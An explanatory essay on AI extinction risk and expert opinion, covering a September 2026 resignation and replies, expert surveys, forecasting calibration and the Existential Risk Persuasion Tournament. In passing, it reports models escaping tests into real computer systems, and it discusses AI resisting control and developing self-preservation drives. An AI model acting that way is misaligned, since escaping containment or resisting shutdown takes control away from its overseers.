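# How Far Expert Opinion Should Shape Feelings and Policy About AI Risk

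## What is being asked when people ask how worried to be about AI?

Several companies are trying to build artificial intelligence (AI) that outperforms people at nearly every kind of mental work. Researchers call such a system superintelligence, and some of them think it could slip out of human control and kill a great many people, perhaps everyone. Others in the field find this vague or far-fetched. Most citizens and legislators can't inspect the systems or follow the technical arguments closely, so they have to decide how much specialists' opinions should influence what they believe about the danger, how worried they are, and what they want done.

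For years, few people took much interest in this question. Kahn (2026) recalls in *Push for AI regulation mounts* that warnings from famous people occasionally made headlines, but when politicians argued about AI at all, they argued about data centres, utility bills, jobs and mental health. That changed in the second week of September 2026.

### The warnings and the replies

On 8 September Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and explained why in a thread on X. He had worked on pretraining (the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text) for about three years, mostly at OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and for the last four months at Anthropic. He wrote that the people building AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all", and could do so "by the end of the decade". He accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence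 and gambling with our lives". Two days later, Fortune (2026) reported that the post had more than 150 million views.

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied the same night. Alignment is the work of making AI systems pursue what people intend. Hubinger wrote that Coxon was correct and gave his own estimate, which Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes: "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." He thought Anthropic was doing what it could, but wrote that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". He then narrowed the claim, according to Fox LA's *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'*, writing that "the risk from present models is low" and that he was worried about superintelligence arising from recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do more and more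 of the work of building their successors.

Coxon spent the next day giving interviews. TMZ's *Ex-Anthropic Researcher Jacob Coxon Explains Why He Exposed A.I. Fears* (2026) paraphrases him as saying on CNN that current AI is no threat to civilisation but that its rate of improvement terrifies him. In Axios' *Scoop* (2026), he said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, though he expected that pressure to race would make companies cut corners. Neither remark contradicts his thread, which was about systems that nobody had built yet. Gizmodo's *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon's Media Tour Has Begun* notes that he also acknowledged he was revealing no secrets. A separate Fortune article (2026) counts at least four times since 2023 when more senior people had said much the same. Coxon attributed the reaction to timing. PBS reports that over the summer, OpenAI and Anthropic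 had each disclosed, within about a week of each other, that models of theirs had escaped from tests and got into real computer systems.

The heads of both companies then came out in favour of slowing down. Sam Altman of OpenAI told Fortune on Friday 11 September that he favoured an industry-wide slowdown coordinated with his rivals. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published that weekend, Anthropic's chief executive wrote, "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models," but added that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress" (Amodei, 2026). He proposed that every leading company give outside evaluators the same access as an employee, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of unchecked progress, and that democratic governments try to reach terms with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the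 evaluator access on its own. The other proposals require other companies to take part and, in some cases, changes to the law on what competitors may agree to.

When reporters asked President Trump on 10 September whether he had concerns about AI causing human extinction, he answered, "No, I don't have any." He told them he worried that the United States might fail to "win AI" (Constantin, 2026, *Trump waves off AI extinction fears, EU wants global rules*). A few days later, Vice President Vance acknowledged that any technology has risks but said, "I don't think Americans should be scared of anything." *JD Vance rejects calls to slow AI development* (Sunil, 2026) also quotes him as saying that companies begging for regulation struck him as "a bit of a Trojan horse". Many others made the same accusation of self-interest that week.

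### One warning taken apart

In a few lines of his thread, for example, Coxon passes on an estimate of fact, judges how bad the outcome would be, reports a feeling and suggests a policy. Nearly everyone who joined the argument failed to distinguish these, but evidence that settles one may have no bearing on another.

Read strictly, Coxon's sentence reports a belief among AI's builders that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. It would be true even if all of them were mistaken. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the industry, makes good use of this distinction in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026). He argues that three years in the companies put Coxon in a position to testify to what people there commonly think, but gave him no special knowledge of how a machine would wipe out a species. Some coverage lost the distinction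 within a day. TMZ reported that Coxon himself believed AI could kill everyone by 2030 "without regulation", which turns a report about colleagues into a personal forecast and adds a condition that his sentence lacks.

The word "could" is also ambiguous, because someone who thinks the chance is one in a thousand can say that AI could kill everyone, and so can someone who thinks it is one in two. Davila Montenegro (2026), a physicist writing for science editors, argues in *When an AI Warning Becomes a Deadline for Human Extinction* that journalists should keep the word, because a possible outcome repeated without it soon turns into a prediction with a date. He adds that a forecast needs a clearly defined event. A big cyberattack, the collapse of institutions and the death of everyone are different events, and evidence that AI could contribute to a cyberattack doesn't by itself give a probability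 for extinction.

Hubinger did give a number, of the kind philosophers call a *credence*: how likely a person takes a claim to be, stated as a probability. A credence of 10% means that he finds the event about as likely as drawing the one black ball from a bag of ten. Unlike an insurer's figure for house fires, it doesn't come from counting past cases, because there are no past AI extinctions to count. A person's credence that AI will cause an existential catastrophe is informally called *p(doom)*, where p stands for probability. *Existential risk* is the chance of human extinction or of a comparably permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI who joined its board that week, wrote that he expects people to "permanently lose control" of superintelligence if they build it before alignment methods are sturdier, and that most people could then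 die. Under the second part of the definition, that would be an existential catastrophe even if some people survived.

"Doom" has no fixed meaning, so two people's figures for p(doom) may refer to different outcomes. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports several such figures. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for work on neural networks, has estimated a 10% to 20% chance that AI causes human extinction. Amodei's 25% is for things going "really, really badly", which might include many outcomes short of extinction, so one person could consistently hold both views.

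Hubinger's post is more exact than most, but readers still had to read it closely. He wrote "more than 10%", which could mean 12% or 50%, but the headline of Maxwell (2026), *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'*, dropped the "more than". He also wrote "within the next decade", which runs to 2036, whereas Coxon's "end of the decade" is about four years off. If the danger were the same every year, a 10% chance over ten years would mean a little over 4% by the end of 2030. Hubinger probably doesn't think it is, since he is worried about a kind of system that doesn't exist yet. In that case, the share of the risk that falls by then depends on when he expects such a system to arrive.

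A harder question is what the person giving the number assumes people will do. Maxwell's article presents Hubinger's figure as applying to a future "without proper safeguards", but he attached no such condition in the post. Christiano did attach one. An estimate with a condition can differ greatly from one without. Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone puts the chance of catastrophe at 20% if companies race and 2% if they slow down, and thinks each course equally likely. Asked for a single figure, this person will say 11%. A legislator deciding whether to slow the companies down needs the 20% and the 2%, and can't recover them from the 11%. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) rejects the picture of AI as a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster. In Amodei's view, the size of the risk depends on choices, so any overall estimate already includes a guess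 about policy.

Coxon judges how bad things are when he writes, "No other human activity poses this level of danger." The word "danger" covers both how likely a harm is and how great it would be, so one can't tell whether he thinks AI is more likely to kill everyone than, say, nuclear weapons are, or would be worse if it did. How many people would die and whether survivors could rebuild are questions of fact, but how much those losses matter is a question of value. In judging extinction, one person may count the deaths of the eight billion or so people now alive, and another may add all the generations who would never be born. They could agree on every fact and still disagree enormously about what is at stake. Slower progress also brings losses. Amodei's father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later, and Amodei mentions this early in his essay, before he argues for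 going slower.

Coxon describes the feeling when he writes of executives and senior researchers that "I hear the same people express fear privately". He offers this as evidence that they are sincere. It is decent evidence of that, but weaker evidence that they are right. Even so, a reader who learns that the insiders are frightened will probably take it as a reason to be frightened too. Coxon seems to want something like this, at least from his former colleagues, whom he asks to consider what the next few years "will actually feel like".

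He offers his policy more as a suggestion than a demand. He doubts that the world is on track to prevent a global race, and says that preventing one may require "a temporary ban on improving model capabilities". The estimate alone does not imply that policy. One would also have to believe that a ban would lower the risk, that enough governments and companies would comply, and that the delay would be worthwhile.

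Officials who deal with dangerous chemicals or unsafe bridges have long had names for part of this division. *Risk assessment* is estimating how likely a harm is and how bad it would be. *Risk management* is deciding what to do about it, given the assessment, the costs of acting and what people value. Hubinger's 10% and his statement that present models pose little risk are both risk assessments, and they are consistent because they concern different systems. Amodei's plan for embedded evaluators is risk management. Fear has no obvious place in either, which may be why arguments about AI so often stall on it. Some people treat it as a sign that the assessed risk is high, some as a mistake for officials to correct, and some as a consideration that risk management ought to respect.

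### Agreement that stops partway

Coxon and Hubinger agree that AI could kill everyone, but Coxon left and says neither company is acting responsibly, while Hubinger stayed and thinks his employer is doing its best. According to Coxon, the people at Anthropic understand the stakes and carry on because they think nobody else will act responsibly, so they had better get there first. He disagrees with them largely about rivals, and no estimate of p(doom) would settle that disagreement.

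Amodei's earlier and later views differ in a similar way. When others proposed a pause in 2023, he was already warning in public about serious risks, but he thought a pause made little sense. He didn't see how anyone would use the extra time, because researchers could learn little about controlling stronger models from the weak ones of that period. He compares this to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. By 2026 he had grown more alarmed, partly because AI was speeding up its own development. He had also come to think that researchers could learn so much from current models that an extra year or two of study could greatly reduce the danger. Someone could share his alarm entirely and still doubt that an extra year of research would help much.

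Neither politician's reply quite denies the estimate. Vance told Americans how to feel but gave no probability. A listener could accept Hubinger's figure, agree that extinction would be as bad as anything can be, and still agree with Vance that being scared helps nobody. Trump's answer is harder to interpret. When he says he has no concerns about extinction, he may mean that he thinks it very unlikely, that it doesn't trouble him, or that something else matters more. His next remarks, about losing to China, suggest that the last of these is at least part of it. Evidence about how capable AI systems are would be a good reply if he thinks extinction very unlikely. But if his real objection is that a slowdown would hand the lead to a rival, the same evidence could easily make him want to go faster.

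People who accept the same number often feel quite differently about it. Axios describes a 10% p(doom) inside a laboratory as shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology. People outside hear it as they would hear an aircraft maker's head of safety announce before take-off that the next generation of planes has a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe. Neither reaction is obviously mistaken. Researchers who have lived with the figure for years may simply have got used to it. Amodei (2026) gives a high estimate but dislikes the mood that often goes with one. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he warns against "doomerism", by which he means treating AI risk in a quasi-religious way, and calls the belief that doom is inevitable false and self-fulfilling.

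People with very different estimates of the risk can also want similar things. Sauvik Das, who works on AI and cybersecurity at Carnegie Mellon University, says in ABC11's *What are the top threats posed by AI* (2026) that he sees no plausible way for a model to improve itself beyond human control. But he thinks AI could make it drastically easier for a malevolent person to obtain a biological weapon, which is reason enough for strict safeguards, whatever one thinks about extinction. Marcus tells his readers not to worry about dying by 2030, yet suggests in the same essay that helping OpenAI and Anthropic grow may be among humanity's worst acts. The commentator Dave Karpf agrees with Amodei that a commercial race makes serious harm more likely, but in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) he objects to letting the head of the company that is currently winning set the pace.

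### Whose answer should count

Someone who asks "How worried should I be?" about AI may want a probability, a judgement of what is at stake, advice about how to feel, or suggestions for what to do. The main positions in the dispute differ over which of these requests experts are entitled to answer.

Some people think public worry and public policy should follow the experts, because those who build the systems and see models before release know the most. Others would follow public concern, even where specialists think the fears are exaggerated, because the people who would bear a risk are entitled to a say in whether anyone takes it. A third group distrusts the numbers altogether. Gold (2026) explains why in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, replying to Hubinger that a probability sounds like expertise even though nobody has ever observed an extinction caused by AI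 and no established field has a record of predicting one. A fourth group would use experts only for facts. They would accept Hubinger's estimate of how likely catastrophe is and leave everyone else to decide how bad it would be, how to feel about it and what to do. This division is attractive as long as his estimate doesn't already depend on what everyone else decides.

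## What do AI experts think the risk is, and how far do they disagree?

Hubinger's "more than 10%" is one man's estimate, but several teams have surveyed hundreds or thousands of specialists about AI risk. Their best-known results come from serious surveys and seem to contradict each other, because the teams asked different people about different things. One survey found that AI researchers see a 5% chance that AI wipes out humanity. Another found that only 3% of them are most worried about that. A third found that experts see at least a one-in-ten chance of catastrophe from most kinds of AI risk within five years.

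### One question, four wordings

The 5% figure dates from October 2023, when AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, wrote to about 20,000 people who had recently published at five leading AI conferences or in one journal. It offered them $50 and told them only that the subject was the future of AI progress. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* that 2,778 people took part, a response rate of 15%. Nearly all answered a general question about how good or bad advanced AI would be for humanity in the long run. Each also got one of three questions, chosen at random, about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

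| What the question asked about | Answers | Median | Share giving at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI advances causing extinction or disempowerment, at any time | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| Human inability to control AI causing it | 661 | 10% | 51% |
| AI advances causing it within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 41% |
| An "extremely bad" long-run outcome, such as extinction, once machines beat people at every task | 2,704 | 5% | 38% |

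Losing control of AI is only one of the ways AI could cause extinction, so extinction by that route can't be likelier than extinction from AI by any route. Yet people asked the narrower question gave a median answer of 10%, while people asked the broader one gave 5%. (The median is the middle answer when all the answers are sorted by size.) The two groups' answers differed less than their medians did. People tend to answer in round numbers, so the median stays at 5% until half of them say 10% or more, and then it jumps. The share who said 10% or more was 51% for the narrower question and 47% for the broader one, a gap that chance alone could produce in groups of this size.

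The choice of average matters more. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a mean answer of 16.2% to the broadest question, more than three times the median of 5%. Five people who answered 0%, 1%, 5%, 15% and 60% would have exactly that median and mean, and raising the last answer to 95% would change only the mean. The median describes a researcher in the middle, while the mean gives equal weight to every estimate, including those of people who are nearly certain of disaster. A journalist can accurately quote either figure as long as they tell readers which one it is.

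Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* says headlines in January 2024 were variations on the claim that researchers see a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity. Those headlines left out disempowerment, which the 5% also covers. Katja Grace, who leads the survey, acknowledges in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that nobody knows how much of the 5% is for literal extinction, and that some respondents who wrote comments had other disasters in mind.

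Scientific American also suspects that the survey overstated alarm, which could happen if worried researchers were more likely to take it. In a comment on *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, Paul Christiano calculated that if they were three times as likely to respond, the roughly 40% who gave at least a 10% chance would represent about 20% of the field. Grace doubts that the bias is nearly that large. Respondents who said they had thought little or very little about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5%, and alarm about the subject is unlikely to be why they took the survey. This is good evidence against the simplest form of the concern, though it can't show how the 85% who didn't respond would have answered.

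A better reason for caution is that the survey's forecasts depended heavily on wording. When AI Impacts asked by what year machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, the combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047. When it asked about every occupation instead, the date was 2116. An occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, so the two dates ought to be close. Since wording can move a forecast by about 70 years, the difference between 5% and 10% doesn't deserve much weight.

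Someone who gives extremely bad outcomes a 5% chance may still be optimistic overall. About two-thirds of respondents thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, and nearly half of that group still gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance. Of the 671 people asked about other people's concerns about AI, 55% attributed those concerns largely or almost entirely to misunderstandings of AI research.

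### A probability or a worry

In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) at University College London say they think it is a mistake to ask researchers for probabilities at all. In their view, such questions treat researchers as having special knowledge of the future, and hide how varied and unsure their opinions are. In the summer of 2024 the team invited 99,516 people who had published AI papers to take a survey that included an open question: "What one thing most worries you about AI?"

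The team sorted 3,718 answers by hand into about 50 categories, with up to three per answer. Malicious use was the most common, at 10.6%, followed by misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and the effect on jobs (7.1%). Existential risk got 3.4%, less than hype or bias. In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, written for a general audience, team member Karanam answers, "Our survey suggests not."

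The survey doesn't support quite so much. Someone who thinks extinction has a 5% chance and a flood of fake news is nearly certain could easily name fake news as their greatest worry. The AI Impacts respondents, who could rate eleven dangers separately, seem to have thought along these lines. 86% of them said false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, and a majority also gave at least a 5% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. The two surveys are compatible, because we can infer little from someone's greatest worry about how likely they think the other dangers are.

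The ranking also depends on how finely the coders divided the answers. Existential risk has its own category, but so do alignment and control (4.0%), advanced AI (2.0%), safety (1.6%) and disempowerment (1.0%). Together, these five could come to as much as 12%, more than any single category. But the categories about how people use AI can be merged too, and nearly a quarter of the answers mentioned malicious use, misuse, overuse or uncritical use. However the answers are grouped, researchers answering in their own words talk more about what people will do with AI than about what AI will do by itself.

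Grace defends asking for numbers by arguing that any policy on AI already relies on some guess about the future. She also thinks, rightly, that even unreliable guesses are informative, because they refute the old assumption that nobody who works in AI is worried about existential risk. Researchers' answers to an open question about their worries are a good guide to what concerns them, but reveal little about how likely they think any outcome is.

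### Which harm, and by when

The most alarming figures come from *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's reasons and can then revise their answers. The study surveyed 272 experts in three rounds between September and November 2025. It covered 24 kinds of AI risk, and each expert estimated harms only for the kinds they knew about. For each kind, they divided 100 points of probability among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. If governments and organisations added no new safeguards, the experts' average estimate of the chance of catastrophe within five years was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. The highest averages were 21.5% for AI with dangerous capabilities and 21% for weapons and cyberattacks.

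"Catastrophe" here means more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or an intangible harm on the scale of civilisation, such as a worldwide collapse of democracy. This threshold is far below extinction. The experts gave false or misleading information a 12.8% chance of reaching it. It is much easier to imagine false information costing $100 billion than killing a million people, and the study doesn't show which of these the experts had in mind. The team first set the financial threshold at $10 billion, but raised it because some of the risks already cost more than that every year.

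Adding up the 18 figures also doesn't give the chance of at least one catastrophe, because the risks overlap and whatever caused one disaster might well cause another. Saeri and colleagues warn against reading the figures this way.

Hubinger gave a single number, but their study also includes an estimate for a world that takes precautions. The experts thought that if governments and companies made "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts", the chance of catastrophe from dangerous capabilities would fall to 12%, as would the chance from weapons and cyberattacks. The team deliberately left those efforts vague, so one expert may have pictured mild reporting rules and another strict licensing.

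The experts agreed little about which risks mattered most. When each picked the three of the 24 risks that concerned them most, 26.8% chose weapons and cyberattacks, 23.5% chose concentration of power, and 22.1% chose disinformation. If everyone had picked at random, each risk would have been chosen by 12.5% of the experts, so even the top concern was picked only about twice as often as chance would predict.

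The time span matters most to people who expect superintelligence late. In the AI Impacts survey, adding "within the next 100 years" lowered the share who gave at least 10% only from 47% to 41%, presumably because most respondents expected the danger to come within a century anyway. A limit of five or ten years would matter more, because the same survey's combined forecast was a 50% chance that machines would beat people at every task by 2047. Someone who accepted all of Hubinger's reasons for fearing superintelligence, but expected it around 2047, would have to give a much lower figure for the next decade.

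The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports on an expert panel that the institute has questioned repeatedly since the summer of 2025, which lets it track opinion as the technology changes. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) attributes roughly half of the spread in the panel's forecasts to disagreement between experts and roughly half to each expert's own uncertainty. A median alone shows neither. The panel has also had trouble with question wording. According to a discussion of the institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the institute revised its first report after a mistake was found in how it had handled a question asking for a metaprediction, a forecast of what other people would judge.

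The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes a question from a more recent round, which concerns a catastrophe that AI directly causes and that kills more than 10% of the world's population, or over 800 million people. The Delphi study's threshold was one million.

### Who counts as an expert

Respondents to the AI Impacts survey had to have published at a leading venue, but they didn't need to know anything about risk. Only about a tenth said they had been particularly interested in the social impact of smarter-than-human machines. Grace and colleagues acknowledge that their respondents are experts in AI research, not in forecasting. The London team surveyed an even broader group, including social scientists who study AI and scientists in other fields who only use it.

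Saeri and colleagues wanted people who knew about harm, so they required their experts to have at least two years in a relevant job, such as one at a safety organisation or a government AI agency, or three substantial research contributions on AI risk or governance. The team acknowledges that people who volunteer for such a study may be more worried than experts in general. The definition of an expert also partly determines the answer, because people who think AI catastrophe is nonsense will seldom spend two years studying it, and people who have spent ten years improving image recognition may have hardly thought about it.

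Selection can have a large effect on the results. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that a self-selected audience at Harvard, who were not experts, gave a mean of 50.5% before the event began. This was much higher than the result from the AI Impacts researchers, who answered almost the same question. Selection can also lower estimates. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, superforecasters gave AI extinction a far lower chance than AI experts did.

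The difference also shows up within a single survey. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) emailed 1,090 people with at least some training or work experience in machine learning and got 111 responses. Respondents rated the statement that people generally overstate catastrophic risks from AI on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Safety researchers averaged 1.57, and respondents in industry averaged 3.57. The exact size of the gap means little, because there were only about ten safety researchers and most came from a fellowship that Field belonged to, though its direction is unsurprising.

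Field found that opinions came in two clusters. People who thought future AI would be a tool without goals also tended to think that one could always switch it off, and that fears of catastrophe were overblown. The other cluster centred on the view that AI is an agent that might resist control. People who expected advanced systems to develop a drive for self-preservation were more likely to think that researchers should worry. The respondents don't divide neatly into two camps, though. About 78% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that people generally overstate those risks, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both. Someone can consistently think that a danger is real and that the loudest warnings are excessive.

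Field suspects that much of the scepticism comes from not knowing the arguments. Most respondents had at most heard of *instrumental convergence*, the idea that an AI with almost any goal would have reason to pursue certain others, such as preserving itself. People who knew it better were less likely to call the risks overstated. But the correlation was only −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in that opinion. Worry may also lead to familiarity, since people who are already worried have more reason to read about alignment. Field also had respondents read a short text, usually one warning of the dangers, and their views hardly changed. If ignorance were the main cause of doubt, one would expect a good explanation to change their views more, although one short text is a weak test.

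Another problem is that most of the people these teams approached never answered. The London team reports a response rate of 7.6%, which matches the share of invitees who started the survey. The 4,260 people whose answers it analysed were just over 4% of those invited, and AI Impacts quotes that lower figure when defending its own response rate of 15%. Field's response rate was about 10%. Saeri and colleagues had a response rate of 20% among the experts they could track, but they also let experts volunteer.

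### What "experts say" can mean

Some findings are consistent despite these differences. False information and the malicious use of AI rank high whether researchers rate a list, write in their own words or pick three concerns out of 24. Most respondents also want safety to get more attention, and 70% of those AI Impacts surveyed thought society should give AI safety research a higher priority. The typical researcher expects AI to do more good than harm. In the London survey, 87% thought the benefits at least balanced the risks.

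The claims "experts say AI could do serious harm" and "most AI researchers surveyed don't rule out a catastrophe" are both safe. "Experts say there is a 5% chance of extinction" is inaccurate, because what at least half of the AI researchers who answered in October 2023 gave was a chance of 5% or more to extinction or permanent disempowerment. "Only 3% of AI researchers worry about extinction" is also inaccurate, because the 3% are those who named it as their greatest worry.

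The phrase also leaves unclear which experts are meant. Coxon was reporting what people inside two companies believe, and none of these surveys separates out staff at the leading laboratories. Across industry in general, though, O'Donovan and colleagues found that researchers were more inclined than others to think the public worries too much about AI. This does little to refute Coxon, because a firm that uses AI to sort invoices has little in common with Anthropic, but it suggests that the mood he described isn't typical of industry. Murphy and colleagues likewise found that the great majority of their panel's forecasts fell far short of AI company heads' predictions about superintelligence.

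Expert opinion may also be changing. In 2023, AI Impacts asked researchers what pace of progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, and 35% chose a slower pace while 39% chose a faster one. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports that in a November 2026 survey, more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems. The two surveys asked different questions, perhaps of different people, so the gap between them doesn't measure how many researchers changed their minds. The possible shift is still a good reason to check the date of any claim about what experts think.

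## What makes a belief about AI catastrophe calibrated, and can anyone check?

Surveys can show what AI researchers believe about catastrophe, but not whether the probabilities they give are accurate. Most forecasts can be checked by waiting to see what happens. A forecaster is *calibrated* if her probabilities match how often the events happen. For example, it rains on about one in ten of the days when she gives rain a 10% chance, and her other percentages hold up as well. Judging calibration takes a record of many forecasts, so nobody can tell from a single "10%" whether the person who gave it is calibrated. This is a serious problem for forecasts of something that can happen only once.

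### How to score a forecaster

The usual measure is the *Brier score*, the squared difference between the probability a forecaster gave and what happened, counting 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it didn't. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a 90% forecast. If the event happens, the score is (0.9 − 1)², or 0.01. If it doesn't, the score is 0.9², or 0.81. Lower is better, and answering 50% to everything scores 0.25. A forecaster's overall score is the average over all their forecasts. Forecasters get their best expected score by stating the probability they believe, so they gain nothing by exaggerating or playing safe.

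Being calibrated doesn't take much skill. Suppose it rains on 30 days out of 100. A forecaster who says 30% every morning is perfectly calibrated, and no help to anyone deciding whether to take an umbrella. Her Brier score is 0.21. A second forecaster says 60% on 40 of the days, of which 24 turn out wet, and 10% on the other 60, of which 6 turn out wet. He is perfectly calibrated too, but he scores 0.15, because he can tell likely days from unlikely ones. This ability is *resolution*. The score breaks down as follows:

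Brier score = calibration error + uncertainty − resolution

The uncertainty depends only on the weather, and here it is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. Neither forecaster has any calibration error. The first also has no resolution, so her score is 0.21. The second has a resolution of 0.06, the average squared gap between the overall 30% and the actual frequency of rain on his two kinds of day.

Suppose one forecaster gives AI catastrophe a 1% chance in the next ten years, another gives it 10%, and ten years pass without one. Their Brier scores are 0.0001 and 0.01, a hundredfold difference that overstates how strongly the outcome favours the first forecaster. The first thought an uneventful decade was 99% likely and the second thought it was 90% likely, so the evidence favours the first by only 0.99/0.90, or 1.1 to 1. Someone who initially found the two forecasts equally credible should now favour the first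 by about 52% to 48%. If both forecasters repeated their figures every decade, it would take about 32 uneventful decades in a row for the odds to reach 20 to 1.

Humanity's survival to 2036 would not, on its own, count much against Hubinger's estimate. A catastrophe would be far more informative, favouring the second forecaster by 10 to 1, but if it were extinction, nobody would be left to compare the forecasts.

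### Experts who had to wait for the answer

Researchers can't score forecasts of extinction, but they can score experts' forecasts of other events. *Overcoming Our Aversion to Acknowledging Our Ignorance* (Gardner and Tetlock, 2011) describes how Philip Tetlock, a psychologist at the University of Pennsylvania, spent years collecting and scoring some 28,000 predictions from about 280 economists, political scientists, intelligence analysts and journalists, on matters such as elections, inflation and war. The average expert did only slightly better than random guessing, and slightly worse than a simple rule of predicting more of the same.

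Experts' style of thinking affected their accuracy, but their qualifications and access to classified information did not. The experts Tetlock called hedgehogs applied one favourite idea to everything, often called things certain or impossible, and did worse than chance. Foxes, who drew on many sources and were less sure of themselves, did better than chance and sometimes beat the simple rule. Foxes also changed their minds more when events surprised them, revising their beliefs by about 59% of the amount that probability theory required, compared with only 19% for hedgehogs, according to Collins in *Expert Political Judgment*.

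Tetlock has complained that reviewers of this work exaggerated how badly the experts did, and people often cite it as proof that experts know nothing. A small side project produced a more encouraging result, which matters more for AI because the forecasts reached much further ahead. In 1988 and 1997, Tetlock asked people how likely various countries were to declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 he also asked about changes to national borders. The last of these forecasts came due in 2022.

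On nuclear weapons, the specialists had an average Brier score of 0.034 and the other forecasters 0.057. Both groups were almost perfectly calibrated, and the specialists scored better because their resolution was twice as high. *Exploring the limits on Meliorism* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) reports that, in their average 25-year forecasts, specialists gave India, Pakistan and North Korea a 71% to 75% chance of becoming nuclear powers, while the other forecasters gave them little more than 50%. All three later tested weapons. Specialists also gave Iran a 52% chance, and it had not declared itself a nuclear power by 2022. On borders, specialists did no better than the other forecasters.

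To explain the difference, Tetlock and colleagues take up a suggestion by a commentator, Treisman, that expertise helps most when events have regular causes that aren't obvious to outsiders. A country needs certain technology and motives to build a nuclear bomb, and a specialist can check for each, whereas borders move for many local reasons. AI catastrophe might be more like the bomb, with a fairly short list of conditions. But nuclear specialists in 1988 could study countries that had already built bombs, and AI researchers have no past catastrophe from which to learn what those conditions are.

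The nuclear result also rests on only 15 specialists. Forecasters had to answer in steps of ten percentage points, and Tetlock and colleagues told them to round down to zero if the chance seemed closer to zero than to 10%. Nearly two-thirds of all answers were zero. Someone who thought the chance was 4% therefore gave the same answer as someone who thought it was one in a million. This is a serious flaw here because much of the argument about AI extinction is over probabilities between those two figures.

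### A tournament about the end of the world

The most ambitious attempt to get careful forecasts of extinction is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. About half of the 169 participants were *superforecasters*, people who had forecast short-range questions accurately in earlier tournaments. The rest were specialists in AI, nuclear weapons, pandemics and other dangers. Participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them in teams from their own group, and finally joined mixed teams, where superforecasters and specialists could try to persuade each other. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk*, a 2023 paper that uses the forecasts, says participants typically spent dozens of hours on the tournament.

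The organisers couldn't pay people for being right about 2100, so they rewarded those who best predicted what other participants would say. They also gave prizes for good written explanations. Hadshar, in an account written with the institute, reports the median forecasts for AI:

| Outcome caused by AI | Forecasters | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than 10% of people die within five years | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
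| | AI specialists | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Fewer than 5,000 people survive | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| | AI specialists | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The specialists' figure for extinction by 2100 is about eight times the superforecasters'. Most of that gap must come from disagreement about what powerful AI would do once it existed, rather than from superforecasters expecting it to arrive later. After the tournament, the organisers asked participants to suppose that by 2070 cheap AI could fully replace human labour, or would transform the world as much as if it could. Among those who answered, the superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1% and the specialists' from 2% to 6%, so the gap shrank only from ninefold to sixfold.

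Participants who were good at predicting other people's forecasts tended to give lower chances of extinction. The top fifth of AI specialists on this measure, a group of five people, had a median of 0.24%. Nobody knows whether people with this skill are also more accurate about the distant future.

Four months of argument changed the participants' forecasts very little. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) say this would be puzzling if the participants had been weighing the evidence methodically, but less so if people mostly look for evidence that they are right, and do so more freely when they will never be embarrassed by the result. As support, they note that the participants most worried about AI gave extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near term, and overestimated how worried everyone else was.

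The failure to agree may also have more mundane causes. In comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, participants complain of hasty notes, slow replies and large teams of mostly anonymous usernames. One commenter adds that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. These complaints make the failure to agree somewhat less informative, because people who had barely talked to each other had little reason to change their minds.

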